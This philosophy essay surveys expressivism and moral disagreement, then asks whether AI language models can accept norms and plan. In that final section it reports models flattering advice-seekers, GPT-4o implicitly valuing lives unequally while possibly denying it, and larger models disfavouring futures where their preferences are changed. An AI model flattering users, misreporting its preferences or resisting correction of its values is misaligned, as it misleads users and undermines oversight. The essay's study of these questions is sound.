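Golub asks whether naturalists can say the same. A normative naturalist identifies wrongness with some natural property, as chemists identify water with H2O. Richard Boyd, for example, holds that "wrong" refers to the property that regulates people's use of the word in a way that tends to make what they say true. The word may then refer to the same property on Earth and Moral Twin Earth, since the two peoples could agree about most particular acts. Golub therefore turns to a community whose whole morality is about preserving personal honour and eliminating impurity. If Kant was right about ethics, Kantian properties can hardly have been regulating that community's use of "wrong", so Boyd would have to say that its members use the word to refer to something else or to nothing.

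Boyd also thinks that extraterrestrial linguists with no moral commitments could discover what our moral words refer to by looking for the properties that best explain what moral talk has achieved. Golub replies that the linguists couldn't tell what counts as an achievement without judging which goals are worth pursuing. If they accepted each community's opinion of its achievements, that community's moral words would refer to whatever it valued.

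Other naturalists use moral theory to help settle what moral words refer to. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord keeps the causal requirement and accepts that if what is good doesn't regulate a community's use of "good", its members don't mean what we mean, although we may still oppose them. David Brink drops the requirement. On his view, anyone who uses "right" intends to pick out whatever makes acts justifiable to other people, and moral theory tells us what that is. The honour community could have this intention and be wrong about nearly everything. But Golub asks what makes it true that its members intend to pick out what is *justifiable*, rather than something else they call "justifiable".

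He answers that the word plays the same practical role for them as for us. He advises naturalists to adopt a hybrid expressivism like Ridge's, which combines attitude and belief. On his view, asking what "wrong" refers to is asking which acts are wrong, a question people have to answer by moral argument.

The being could therefore be almost entirely ignorant of what its own word refers to, whereas nobody could be that wrong about rivers and still be talking about them. Golub accepts this difference because he thinks the main function of normative words is practical.

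Practical roles can also differ slightly. Calling an act wrong might go with anger in one community and not in another. If slight differences never made concepts distinct, a long enough chain of them would make any two concepts the same. Golub therefore allows that the concepts differ, and says that people can still disagree as long as their attitudes conflict in practice. On this view, we could disagree with the being even if it has no exact counterpart of our moral "wrong", which it may not, though "vorn" could still match the all-things-considered "ought".

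### One fixed standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, would reject the interpreter's translation. In a series of 2008 posts, now on the discussion site LessWrong, he argues that "should" refers to one fixed standard based on human values.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who wonder what they should do are asking one particular, very complicated question about life, happiness, fairness, freedom and much else, and what we would make of these if we knew more and had heard better arguments. This is easy to mistake for relativism, but he doesn't think that "should" means "whatever the speaker wants", or even "whatever human beings want". On his view, humans happen to be built to ask this question, but that doesn't make the answer true, any more than a pocket calculator makes it true that 2 + 3 is 5. If a pill made everyone want to commit murder, people would begin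 to ask a different question, and murder would be as wrong as before. Everyone alive could also be mistaken about part of the answer.

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who care above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They fight wars over which heaps are correct, without realising that the heaps they favour each contain a prime number of pebbles. A human who works this out has nothing to dispute with them, since she can agree that seven is prime and eight isn't. The aliens could learn what we mean by "should", agree that nobody should go to war over pebbles, and keep fighting. Their own word needs a different translation, such as "should2".

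Using separate words for our "should" and the aliens' "should2" helps keep people who conclude that they should respect the aliens' way of life from expecting the same respect in return. The rules of should2 may not require it, and the aliens won't care that ours do.

On this view, the being in the valley should spare the town whatever its motives, so Yudkowsky and Gibbard agree that "should" applies to it. They disagree about how to interpret what the being says. Yudkowsky would take "We vorn build here" as a claim about the being's own standard, and that claim may well be true.

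Hare's islanders are human, so Yudkowsky can say that they and the missionary are asking the same question, and that the islanders would stop admiring scalp collectors if they knew more. That agrees with Hare's verdict, but it depends on a guess about psychology. If no amount of knowledge or argument would change the islanders' minds, they would be in the same position as the pebble-sorters, and on Yudkowsky's view they and the missionary would not disagree. Yet their conversation on the beach could be the same in both cases. It is hard to believe that whether two people disagree now depends on what they would conclude after endless reflection.

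Yudkowsky can reply that the two sides conflict in either case, and that parties can fight without disagreeing about anything, as two dogs fight over a bone. But suppose a young islander wonders whether to take a stranger's scalp. The elders say he ought to, and the missionary says he ought not to. If they mean different things by "ought", both may have told him the truth, although he asked only one question. Yudkowsky could say that the boy was asking the elders' question and the missionary answered a different one. It is more natural to say, with Gibbard, that the boy asked what to do and received two conflicting answers.

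The fixed-standard view is more believable for the pebble-sorters, because their word seems to apply only to heaps. If they also used it to decide whether to dig up the gravel under a town, the same difficulty would arise.

### A word with the same role and a different application

The missionary's case suggests that words with the same practical role have the same meaning. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what happens if such words can still ascribe different properties. Suppose that another community's word "ought\*" guides action just as our "ought" does, but applies to different acts. It may be true that a woman ought to stay and that she ought\* to leave. We can tell her that she ought to do what she ought to do, but the other community can tell her that she ought\* to do what she ought\* to do. If we say that she has more reason to follow our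 word, they can say that she has more reason\* to follow theirs. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", borrowing the phrase from Tristram McPherson.

Eklund's challenge need not trouble everyone. Yudkowsky, for one, already accepts that there are truths about both should and should2. Eklund is addressing "ardent realists", who think that reality itself favours some acts over others. They need something that makes our concepts better than the alternatives. If they describe it in normative terms, the other community will have a rival description, and if they use non-normative terms, it is unclear why anyone deciding what to do should care about it.

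One way out is to show that two words can't share a role and differ in what they apply to. Some philosophers hope that expressivism can show this, and Eklund considers several attempts:

- Gibbard describes a "last ought before action", the one people use when all the facts are in and they still have to decide. Perhaps every thinker needs a concept with that role. It doesn't follow that everyone's concept picks out the same acts.
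- Perhaps the role has enough structure to fix what the word applies to. Hare tried to derive a form of consequentialism from general features of moral judgement. But a realist could use the same strategy, and the more specific the role is, the easier it becomes to imagine a community whose words have a slightly different one.
- A minimalist about truth who approves of an act will say both that it is true that one ought to do it and that it is true that one ought\* to do it. For her, the two words never come apart. Eklund answers that this only reflects how she voices her approval, and has nothing to do with what reality favours.

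In an earlier paper (2022), Golub argued that we can ignore an alternative concept unless it competes with ours. If it does, we can argue in the ordinary way that our "ought" claims are true and the other community's are false. Eklund asks what would make ours the true ones. If the answer is how the world is, realists can say that too, and if the answer is the role of the word, the earlier difficulties return. He concludes that expressivism offers no solution that other views lack.

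Eklund seems to be right, but his point does little damage to Gibbard's view. Gibbard allows that Hera and Zeus may never persuade each other, and he can say that one of them is wrong without claiming that reality settles their dispute. If the being's "vorn" is like "ought\*", the speaker can still reject the plan it expresses.

Eklund also sketches a different role for expressivism. A woman who knows what she ought to do and what she ought\* to do may still wonder what to do. Perhaps that isn't a question of fact and she can answer it only by deciding, as Clarke-Doane also suggests. The speaker and the being could then both be right in their own terms and still be opposed about whether to build.

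### What people take for granted when they argue

The missionary and the islanders at least talk to each other. Pérez Carballo and Santorio (2016), in *Communication for Expressivists*, argue that this commits them to seeking more than agreement. Their argument begins with Gibbard's idea that normative talk coordinates people. A new community could toss a coin to decide which side of the road to drive on. Two friends planning an evening can bargain, so that one chooses the restaurant and the other the opera. But people don't toss coins or trade concessions to settle whether tax evasion is wrong.

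Suppose that Brad tells Anne that cannibalism is wrong. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Anne thinks she may accept any answer she likes, she can find nothing amiss in Brad's claim and still ignore it. People can treat a suggestion this way ("Perfectly good idea, but no"), but not an assertion. So Brad's assertion has a point only if he takes it for granted that Anne recognises some limit on what she may accept.
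2. Anne can see this. If she denies that there is a limit, she has left the discussion. If she goes along with it, she accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, whatever she privately believes. The same goes for Brad.
3. If Anne and Brad were subject to different limits, a claim that was fine for her to accept might be one that he ought to reject, and he would have no reason to take her word for it. So they take it for granted that there is a system of norms that neither of them ought to rule out: ∃n ∀s Ought(n ∈ Acc(s)). Here s stands for a speaker, n for a system of norms, and Acc(s) for all the systems compatible with what s accepts.
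4. People raise a question in order to settle it, so they also take it for granted that they ought to end up with one and the same system: Ought(∃n ∀s Acc(s) = {n}).
5. They therefore take it for granted that there is one particular system on which they both ought to converge: ∃n ∀s Ought(Acc(s) = {n}).

A "system" here has to answer only the questions under discussion. If Alice thinks that ethics rules out meat but doesn't settle whether to be a vegetarian or a vegan, she can still argue with Bob about meat. The "ought" concerns what practical rationality, rather than morality, requires of someone who has chosen to take part in the conversation. The argument doesn't show that there is a correct system of norms, since people can take something for granted whether or not it is true.

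Pérez Carballo and Santorio acknowledge that they haven't explained why two people who never talk should think themselves subject to the same standard. If the being never discusses the dam with the townspeople, it makes no assumption about sharing a standard with them. When the speaker and her neighbour discuss the dam, they assume only that the two of them ought to reach the same answer. They can conclude that the being ought to stop, even if it has no obligation to agree.

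Learning the language wouldn't be enough to change this. The being could bargain with the townspeople over another gorge without claiming that anyone ought to do anything. If it argued that it vorn build, it would have to treat their objections as bearing on its own view, but only while it chose to keep arguing. This argument leaves out the silent outsider, whom Gibbard's disagreement in plan covers because it requires no conversation.

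### Why people agree as much as they do

Gibbard's theory treats normative judgements as plans. In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), he extends it by treating claims about what words mean as normative too, so that to say what "steal" means is partly to plan how to use it. Schroeder objects to this extension in *Convergence in Plan* (2022). People can plan in countless ways, so if normative judgements are plans, we might expect people to disagree far more than they do. For example, nobody plans to use "steal" to mean "give a gift", though the theory seems to leave that plan open.

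Schroeder distinguishes high-octane from low-octane explanations of agreement. A high-octane explanation, such as Gibbard's argument that plans have to follow natural differences, shows that every rational thinker is committed to a claim. A low-octane explanation appeals to history or psychology. For example, people for most of history thought they owed less to those far away, perhaps because helping neighbours benefited people in small bands of hunter-gatherers. That would explain the belief without giving anyone a reason to share it.

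Agreement about "steal" calls for something in between, which Schroeder illustrates with noughts and crosses. Players who want to avoid losing adopt similar strategies because most alternatives do worse. Similarly, anyone who wants English speakers to understand her will do badly if she uses "steal" to mean "give a gift". Expressivists can therefore accept widespread agreement.

These explanations also suggest how much agreement to expect from an outsider. If Gibbard is right about what every planner is committed to, the being is committed to it as well. But it doesn't share the evolutionary and cultural history that led people to similar views about killing. If it wants to talk to the townspeople, it has good reason to use "lake" and "steal" as they do, and it may learn to use "ought" fluently, but learning these words wouldn't give it a plan to spare them.

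Schroeder also considers what Gibbard's extension implies for disputes about "ought" itself. If claims about meaning are plans, then expressivists and cognitivists disagree partly about how to use the word, and he would like to say that both plans are reasonable but isn't sure he can. Before chemists discovered what water is made of, speakers may have had no settled practice about whether to call a different liquid "water", so more than one plan could have served them. But expressivists and cognitivists already know how people use "ought". The interpreter in the valley may have more freedom, because nobody has translated "vorn" before.

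## Can a coherent outsider be mistaken?

The being in the valley might change its mind if it vividly imagined what drowning was like. Gibbard also imagines an agent who would not change his mind this way, a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, considers them calmly and has consistent plans. If he pictures his victims' pain more clearly, he only looks forward to it more.

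Many economists treat rationality as a kind of consistency, and by that standard there is nothing wrong with a coherent Caligula who wants to torture people. Gibbard disagrees, and Railton (2022), in *Expressivism and Objectivity*, describes him insisting to baffled economists at conferences that some ends aren't worth wanting even if a person can pursue them consistently. In *Thinking How to Live*, Gibbard says that a plan can be crazy even though the planner's concepts are in good order, and that such plans amount to "vastly mistaken views of what, in itself, is good". He can therefore say that the victims' pain gives Caligula a reason to stop. On his theory, saying so expresses a plan to count their pain against torturing them if one is Caligula, with all of Caligula's tastes.

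Street concludes that Caligula has no reason not to torture people, since nothing he values counts against it. *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Kurth 2014) notes that Street finds it a problem for her view that Caligula "is not making a mistake", though she thinks she can still call him despicable. Street and Gibbard could agree entirely about Caligula's psychology, including that no argument would move him.

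### Would cruelty be wrong if everyone enjoyed it?

Suppose that Claudia, an imaginary Roman, condemns Caligula for torturing people. If her judgement expresses an attitude, it may seem that torture is wrong only because people have that attitude, and would be acceptable if they all came to share his tastes.

That would follow if "wrong" meant "disapproved of by me". Caligula would then speak truly when he said that torture wasn't wrong. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, lists three ordinary convictions that such a view seems to contradict:

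- People can be mistaken about whether something is wrong.
- If one person thinks an act is wrong and another thinks it is right, at least one of them is mistaken.
- If we hadn't thought that a wrong act was wrong, it would still have been wrong.

Quasi-realists try to show that expressivists are entitled to say all this. They treat the last conviction as a moral judgement, not as a theory about where wrongness comes from. When Claudia says that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, she is judging what people ought to do in a situation where their attitudes are different. *Expressivism and moral independence* (Salinger 2023) explains Blackburn's version, on which she refuses to make her disapproval conditional on her own sensibility. On Gibbard's account, she plans not to torture anyone, even in situations where she and everyone else would enjoy it.

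Gibbard's pairs of worlds and hyperplans make the reply more exact. What people approve of is a fact about a world. To find out whether people ought to torture in a world where all of Rome enjoys it, we look at what the hyperplan in the pair prescribes for that world, not at what the Romans there plan. If Claudia accepts only hyperplans that forbid torture whatever people enjoy, she will say that the Romans in that world ought not to torture, because changing their attitudes changes the situation she is judging but not the plan she judges it by.

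Quasi-realists can read the other two convictions similarly. As Streumer suggests, someone who says that people can be mistaken may be expressing approval of a willingness to revise one's disapproval in response to new information. Someone who says that one of two opponents must be mistaken may be expressing disapproval of the two reacting in opposite ways to the same facts. Most quasi-realists also accept minimalism about truth, which lets Claudia say it is *true* that torture is wrong.

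Claudia can therefore say that Caligula ought to stop, and that he would still be mistaken if every Roman cheered him on. But Caligula can use the same reply. If he plans to torture people even if he grows gentle, he can say that torture would be right even if he came to hate it. Quasi-realists explain what people mean by saying that right and wrong don't depend on attitudes, but their explanation doesn't favour her view over his. To defend her view, she has to point to what he does to his victims, which he already knows about.

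### Expressivism for objectivists

Railton argues that expressivism is especially well suited to a firm objectivist. He traces its reputation for subjectivism partly to Ayer. Ayer rejected the definition of "wrong" as "disapproved of by me", mainly on the grounds that a speaker's feelings don't determine whether a moral judgement is valid. But he also concluded that moral judgements have no validity at all, and allowed that his account might fairly be called "radically subjectivist".

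Railton finds a better model in a 1950 paper by Stevenson about a man who is torn over what to do. If the man's question were whether he disapproves of an act, as a subjectivist holds, he could answer it by examining his feelings, but he would learn only that they were divided and would still have to decide. To decide, he has to think about the alternatives and learn more about them until his attitudes no longer conflict. On the expressivist account, he therefore studies the acts rather than himself, as an objectivist would want.

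Stevenson also thought that moral approval differs from mere liking, in that people feel secure when something they morally approve of prospers, and shocked or indignant when it doesn't. Railton imagines a boss who threatens to sack him unless he submits false invoices. The threat might make him comply, but it wouldn't make him feel secure in a world where people had to do such things. So something can influence a person's behaviour without leading him to approve of that behaviour morally.

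For Railton, a subject is objective if it has standards of correctness that don't depend on anyone's perspective or opinions, and if people have suitable ways of testing their judgements against those standards. He takes his account of this testing from Stevenson, one of whose examples is that we approve of an act more if we approve of its consequences. Caligula could examine the consequences of torture just as carefully as Claudia and end up approving of it even more. Railton's argument shows that an expressivist can be a committed objectivist, but this kind of testing can't settle a dispute between people who respond to the same consequences in opposite ways.

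### Dworkin's dilemma

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that quasi-realism was bound to fail. As Salinger explains Dworkin's dilemma, quasi-realism fails if it can't make room for everything in ordinary moral thought, but if it can, it is no longer an alternative to realism. Dworkin thought that anything quasi-realists said to distinguish themselves from realists would conflict with ordinary moral thought.

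Expressivists usually answer that they differ from realists about the nature of moral *judgement*, which isn't a moral issue. Dreier draws the distinction by asking what explains Claudia's judging that torture is wrong. An expressivist explains it by her attitude to torture, without mentioning wrongness, whereas a realist's explanation has to mention wrongness.

Salinger points out that this answer may beg the question, since Dworkin's supporters will ask why a claim about moral judgement can't also be a moral claim. He therefore proposes the test that a claim has no bearing on a subject if it rules out no answer to the question that defines the subject. Suppose the question for ethics is what to blame people for. "Moral judgements are attitudes" rules out neither "Blame Caligula for torturing people" nor "Never blame anyone for torture", so by this test it isn't a moral claim.

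However, Salinger adds that a claim can be morally relevant without being a moral claim. Someone who holds the moral view that an act is wrong only if people disapprove of it would need facts about attitudes to decide whether Caligula does wrong. Salinger concludes that we can settle whether morality depends on our attitudes only by moral argument. This supports the quasi-realists' reading of "it would still be wrong", but it also means that their theory of moral judgement can't guarantee that morality is objective. They have to give a moral argument for its objectivity, as they would for a claim about torture.

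### Could the critic be fundamentally wrong?

If Caligula can be coherent, well informed and wrong, perhaps Claudia can be too. Andy Egan, in *Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error*, argues that quasi-realists can't allow this. He starts from Blackburn's account of moral doubt, on which worrying that one of my moral views is mistaken is worrying that I would give it up if I improved, for example by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. A view is stable if it would survive every change that the person who holds it would regard as an improvement. Egan's argument runs roughly as follows:

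1. A person is fundamentally mistaken if she has a stable moral view that is false.
2. Claudia can think that Caligula is fundamentally mistaken. His view of torture would survive anything he would call an improvement, but not everything she would call one, such as learning to pity people.
3. She can't think the same of herself. If her view is stable, it would survive everything she would call an improvement, and Blackburn's account gives her nothing else to worry about.
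4. So she can know without any investigation that she isn't fundamentally mistaken, although other people might be.

Nothing obvious entitles Claudia to this special protection, and Blackburn, in *Truth and A Priori Possibility*, denies that quasi-realism does. She can't sincerely say "Torture is wrong, but I'm mistaken about that", but the same is true of any belief. If she is sure that it is raining, she can't sincerely add that she is wrong, yet she doesn't think that being sure guarantees that it is raining.

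Gibbard's world-hyperplan pairs support this reply. Suppose Claudia thinks that people may eat meat, and would still think so after any change she recognises as an improvement. "I am fundamentally mistaken about meat" holds at any pair whose world contains this stable view and whose hyperplan forbids eating meat. Logic doesn't exclude such pairs, and she can leave some open if she isn't certain. But Egan can still ask what her doubt consists in, if it isn't the thought that she might change her mind after improving. A quasi-realist could say that she distrusts her own idea of improvement, since a cruel upbringing might have given her standards by which her cruelty needs no correction. This is a sensible worry, though she would have to use some of her other standards to investigate it.

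### Innocent mistakes

Daskal (2009) argues in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that Gibbard can't explain innocent mistakes, in which we partly endorse what a person does. These mistakes often result from misinformation. In Kurth's example, you plan a holiday at the shore because you have good reason to believe last year's hurricane damage is gone, but it isn't.

Gibbard thinks that a person can also make an innocent mistake without being wrong about any facts. Socrates is in prison and must choose between escaping and drinking hemlock. Under ideal conditions he would choose the hemlock, while his wife Xanthippe would choose to flee. She might think that if one is Socrates, the thing to do is flee but the thing to *plan* is to drink, because it makes sense for him to trust his own improved judgement. Daskal objects that any reason to trust Socrates's judgement about what to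 plan is also a reason to trust it about what to do. He also finds it incoherent to plan to flee while planning to plan the opposite.

Kurth answers that the two plans depend on different assumptions. Xanthippe is confident that fleeing is the thing to do. She then sets this conclusion aside and asks whose judgement to follow if she is Socrates and has come to doubt her own. Her answer is a contingency plan, like a plan for what to do if she wins the lottery, so it doesn't contradict her plan to flee.

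Daskal's harder case is Mortis, a psychopath who would prefer to murder even under ideal conditions and who can't identify a better adviser than the idealised version of himself. Daskal thinks that when we plan for being Mortis, we have to defer to that adviser, so murder is the thing to do. But he also thinks that it is still wrong, and that no plan can express this further judgement:

- I might plan not to murder if I am in Mortis's circumstances but have my own mind. You would then be planning for a case in which you have yours, so we wouldn't be agreeing when we both called the murder wrong.
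- I might plan to resent Mortis. But if I were Portis, whose mental constitution is the same as Mortis's, resentment wouldn't be the thing to feel.
- I might plan to feel guilty if I am Mortis. But Mortis can't recognise that he has done anything wrong, so guilt wouldn't be the thing to feel either.

Kurth accepts that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis, but says that Gibbard can also assess Mortis as a planner. We rely on each other's advice, so we need views about whom to trust. For Gibbard, a trustworthy judge must be calm, know the facts and have a normal mental constitution. Caligula illustrates why the first two aren't enough. Mortis lacks a normal mental constitution, so we can give his judgements no weight and say among ourselves that he is mistaken.

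The word "normal" is a weak point in this answer. If it just means "common", people like Caligula would be trustworthy in a world where they outnumbered everyone else. Kurth raises this possibility but sets it aside. Gibbard could mean what is normal in the actual world, but he would then need to explain why being normal in that sense makes someone a good judge.

Gibbard may not have to accept Daskal's starting point. Holmes uses his own standards when he plans for being Mrs Hudson, and we can use ours when we plan for being Mortis. Kurth considers a similar reply but is unsure about it, because Gibbard says very little about planning for such extreme cases. Daskal reasonably requires that an agent be able to apply a plan. "Buy low, sell high" fails this requirement, because nobody can tell at the time whether a price is low. But Mortis can tell whether he is about to kill someone, so he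 could apply the plan not to kill, even though he has no inclination to follow it. If we think he should still spare people, we disagree with Daskal about how to live, and Gibbard's theory allows for that disagreement.

Kurth also suggests that Street could call Caligula innocently mistaken. This seems less promising. She can refuse to trust him, but that wouldn't change what he values, so it wouldn't give him a reason to stop.

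### If realists can say the same things

Reductive realists think that wrongness is a property we could also pick out in purely descriptive terms. Streumer argues that they can copy the quasi-realists. He starts with the version of reductive realism that sounds most relativist, on which "wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by the speaker.

For quasi-realists, "Torture would still have been wrong if we hadn't thought so" expresses disapproval of torture even in circumstances where we don't disapprove of it. Streumer's reductive realist says that the sentence ascribes to torture the property of being disapproved of in this way by the speaker. The sentence is therefore true if the speaker has this disapproval.

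Claudia's and Caligula's judgements might still both be true, if each is about whether the person making it disapproves of torture. Streumer avoids this by making a judgement's truth depend on the attitudes of the person assessing it. Claudia's disapproval makes Caligula's judgement that torture isn't wrong false when she assesses it, and his lack of disapproval makes her judgement that it is wrong false when he assesses it. Neither can consistently count both judgements as true. Expressivists who accept minimalism about truth get the same result.

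Streumer imagines two communities that are exactly alike except that expressivism is true of one and this form of reductive realism is true of the other. Their members condemn the same acts and make the same inferences. When asked why lying is wrong, members of both communities mention facts such as that it undermines trust, and don't mention their own disapproval. Streumer thinks people who knew they belonged to one of these communities couldn't find out which. He suggests the difference between the two theories may therefore be philosophically unimportant.

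He recognises that robust realists may draw another conclusion. If quasi-realist moves can make even "disapproved of by the user" sound objective, perhaps they don't establish objectivity for expressivists either. Robust realists deny that Claudia's judgement could be correct when assessed from her perspective and Caligula's when assessed from his. They will say that neither community can rule this out. An expressivist can ask what "correct from his perspective" means. If it only means that Caligula accepts the judgement, robust realists have to allow it too. If it means that the judgement is correct, Claudia denies it. This reply is fair, but Claudia makes it from her own perspective, so it won't satisfy anyone who wants a standard independent of every perspective.

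The most important of these differences for outsiders is whether their own standards determine what they ought to do. Streumer classifies Street and Harman as agent relativists, who think the truth of a normative judgement depends on the standards of the person it is about. On this view, Caligula's coherence can mean that he isn't ignoring any reason to stop. Gibbard, robust realists and Streumer's reductive realist all allow Claudia to say that he ought to stop, whatever he values.

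Gibbard and robust realists still explain her judgement differently. Dunaway (2022), in *The Metaphysical Conception of Realism*, argues that realists about a subject take it to be more fundamental than their opponents do, giving it a more basic place in explaining everything else. A robust realist can say that Caligula overlooks a basic fact about reasons. Gibbard can also call it a fact that Caligula ought to stop, but he explains that thought by describing a plan. On Gibbard's view, Caligula could know everything science could discover about torture and its victims and still be wrong about what to do.

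## Can AI systems accept norms and make plans?

Suppose one of the watchers on the hillside is a computer running a language model. Engineers train such a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, and then to give answers people approve of. The townspeople describe the dam to the model and ask for its opinion, and it answers that the being ought not to flood the town. When the speaker beside it says this, she expresses norms she accepts or a plan she has made. The model may be in a similar state, or it may only be producing the sentence people tend to write after a story like this.

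Gibbard defines accepting a norm by what the state does, which is to produce avowals and govern conduct, and he leaves open what the state is made of. Together with his later account of planning, this suggests four tests for a machine:

1. Does it avow norms in discussion, and avow much the same ones to everybody?
2. Does whatever produces the avowals also govern its conduct?
3. Do good arguments change what it avows, and does its conduct change as well?
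4. Does it have plans for situations it isn't in, including other agents' situations?

The second test requires a single state to produce both a system's words and its conduct, so it isn't enough for the two to match. Suppose a bank's chatbot advises customers never to share a password, and a separate filter deletes passwords from its own replies. Its conduct matches its advice, but if an engineer removed the filter, the chatbot would give the same advice while revealing passwords.

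### Avowal

Language models state norms fluently. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) describes studies that test them with moral dilemmas, as psychologists test people. In one, researchers adapted a questionnaire that measures moral development and reported that GPT-4 scored in the range of a graduate student. Dai objects that such studies treat the model as a simulated person and consider only which answers it gives to which questions.

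Dai contrasts two views of agency. On the first view, an agent represents its surroundings, has states that specify how things are to be, and acts when the two don't match, so even a simple robot qualifies. On the second, an agent makes decisions according to its own desires, and Dai concludes that AI isn't an ethical agent in this sense. Gibbard's definition falls between the two, since it requires an ability to discuss norms, which the robot lacks, but doesn't mention desires.

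Accepting a norm does require avowals that people make when they aren't censoring themselves, which is a hard condition to apply to a system whose training rewarded approval. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu 2026) cites research on models that tended to tell people seeking advice that they were in the right, instead of pointing out what they had done wrong. If a model condemned the dam to the townspeople and praised it to the being, we would have no reason to think the model accepted either norm.

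Learning by imitation doesn't disqualify a model from accepting norms. Children first say "you mustn't hit" because adults say it, and the norm later governs many of them. A model's normative sentence is merely an imitation if the state that produces it influences nothing else the model does.

### Preferences and choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions. They then looked for utilities that would predict each model's choices. On their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

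P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages, measured against the spread, into a probability. Haphazard choices would fit no set of utilities well. The fit improved as models got larger, and in the largest ones less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

Plans have to be consistent too, so this is a step towards planning. But a preference isn't a normative judgement, since a person can prefer vanilla without thinking anyone ought to.

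The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. For the largest models, more than 60% of the answers named the option with the highest utility based on the model's earlier choices. This result comes closest to the second test, but it compares one kind of written answer with another rather than with actions.

One finding by Mazeika and colleagues looks like a case of avowing one norm and following another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, but the researchers note that the model may deny having such preferences when asked outright. The model might seem to resemble Milgram's volunteers, who avowed norms against hurting people while in the grip of other norms.

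In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) offer a less dramatic explanation. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 of the same countries, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to express a preference, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because this one averaged ratings and didn't calculate rates of exchange.

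Gibbard's distinction between preferring and picking helps to make sense of GPT-4o's choices between lives. These choices may be like a habit of taking the left road when two roads are equally good, in which case they are weak evidence that the model rejects the norm of counting lives equally. The habit could still do harm if someone used the model to make real decisions and gave it no neutral option.

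### What makes the answers change

On Gibbard's account, discussion shapes what people do, so it matters what makes a model's answers change. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. Neither change is a reason to think differently, yet the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human surveys.

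People's answers also depend on how a survey is laid out, and the researchers took their variations from studies of people. So instability doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. But we would doubt that someone accepted a norm about divorce if their opinion depended on which answer was listed first.

In another experiment, the models compared pairs of job application letters that differed in tone, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of the six contrasts. The model might have deliberated, producing a consideration and basing its rating on it, or the change might be one more effect of format. To tell which, we would have to know whether the new ratings fitted the reasons given. Lu cites research that found only a weak correlation between the correctness of models' written reasoning steps and the correctness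 of their final answers.

A proper version of the third test would give a model a good argument in some trials and a bad argument or an irrelevant passage of the same length in others. If only the good argument changed both what the model avowed and what it later did, that would be real evidence that the model responds to argument. If insistence worked just as well, the model would merely be giving in. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues made this comparison.

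Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by retraining it to match a simulated citizens' assembly, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. But retraining a model isn't the same as persuading it. They also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. That preference isn't quite a higher-order norm in Gibbard's sense, because a person can want to keep a taste for opera without thinking that anyone is required to have it.

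### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have tested for plans more directly by looking inside models while they write verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since the model writes one word at a time, it could in principle have picked a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

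The researchers used a tool that divides a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" changed the probable last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. The intended ending also influenced the words leading up to it, such as "like". In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

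This has some of the structure of a plan, because the model selects an end and then produces words that lead to it. The model may not always do this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tool may have missed some.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as a plan only if it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Models that were going to write "accountant" had a feature for that word that made them write "an" rather than "a", and this ability grew with model size. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

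In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui distinguish between whether a model's internal activity at the line break contains information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses that information when it writes. They examined Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read the rhyme from the internal activity, more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

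Two earlier models also show this difference. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" also tends to activate at the line break after such a word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in two still smaller models. He raised the probability of the word "around" from almost nothing to 48% on the best prompt, but only when he intervened just before the rhyming word. The same intervention at the line break had no effect, and a model that selects a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line is hardly planning.

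The same distinction applies to the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found. The researchers could also predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, but norm acceptance requires a state that guides the model's choices, and predicting preferences from this activity doesn't establish that it does so.

### From couplets to Mrs Hudson

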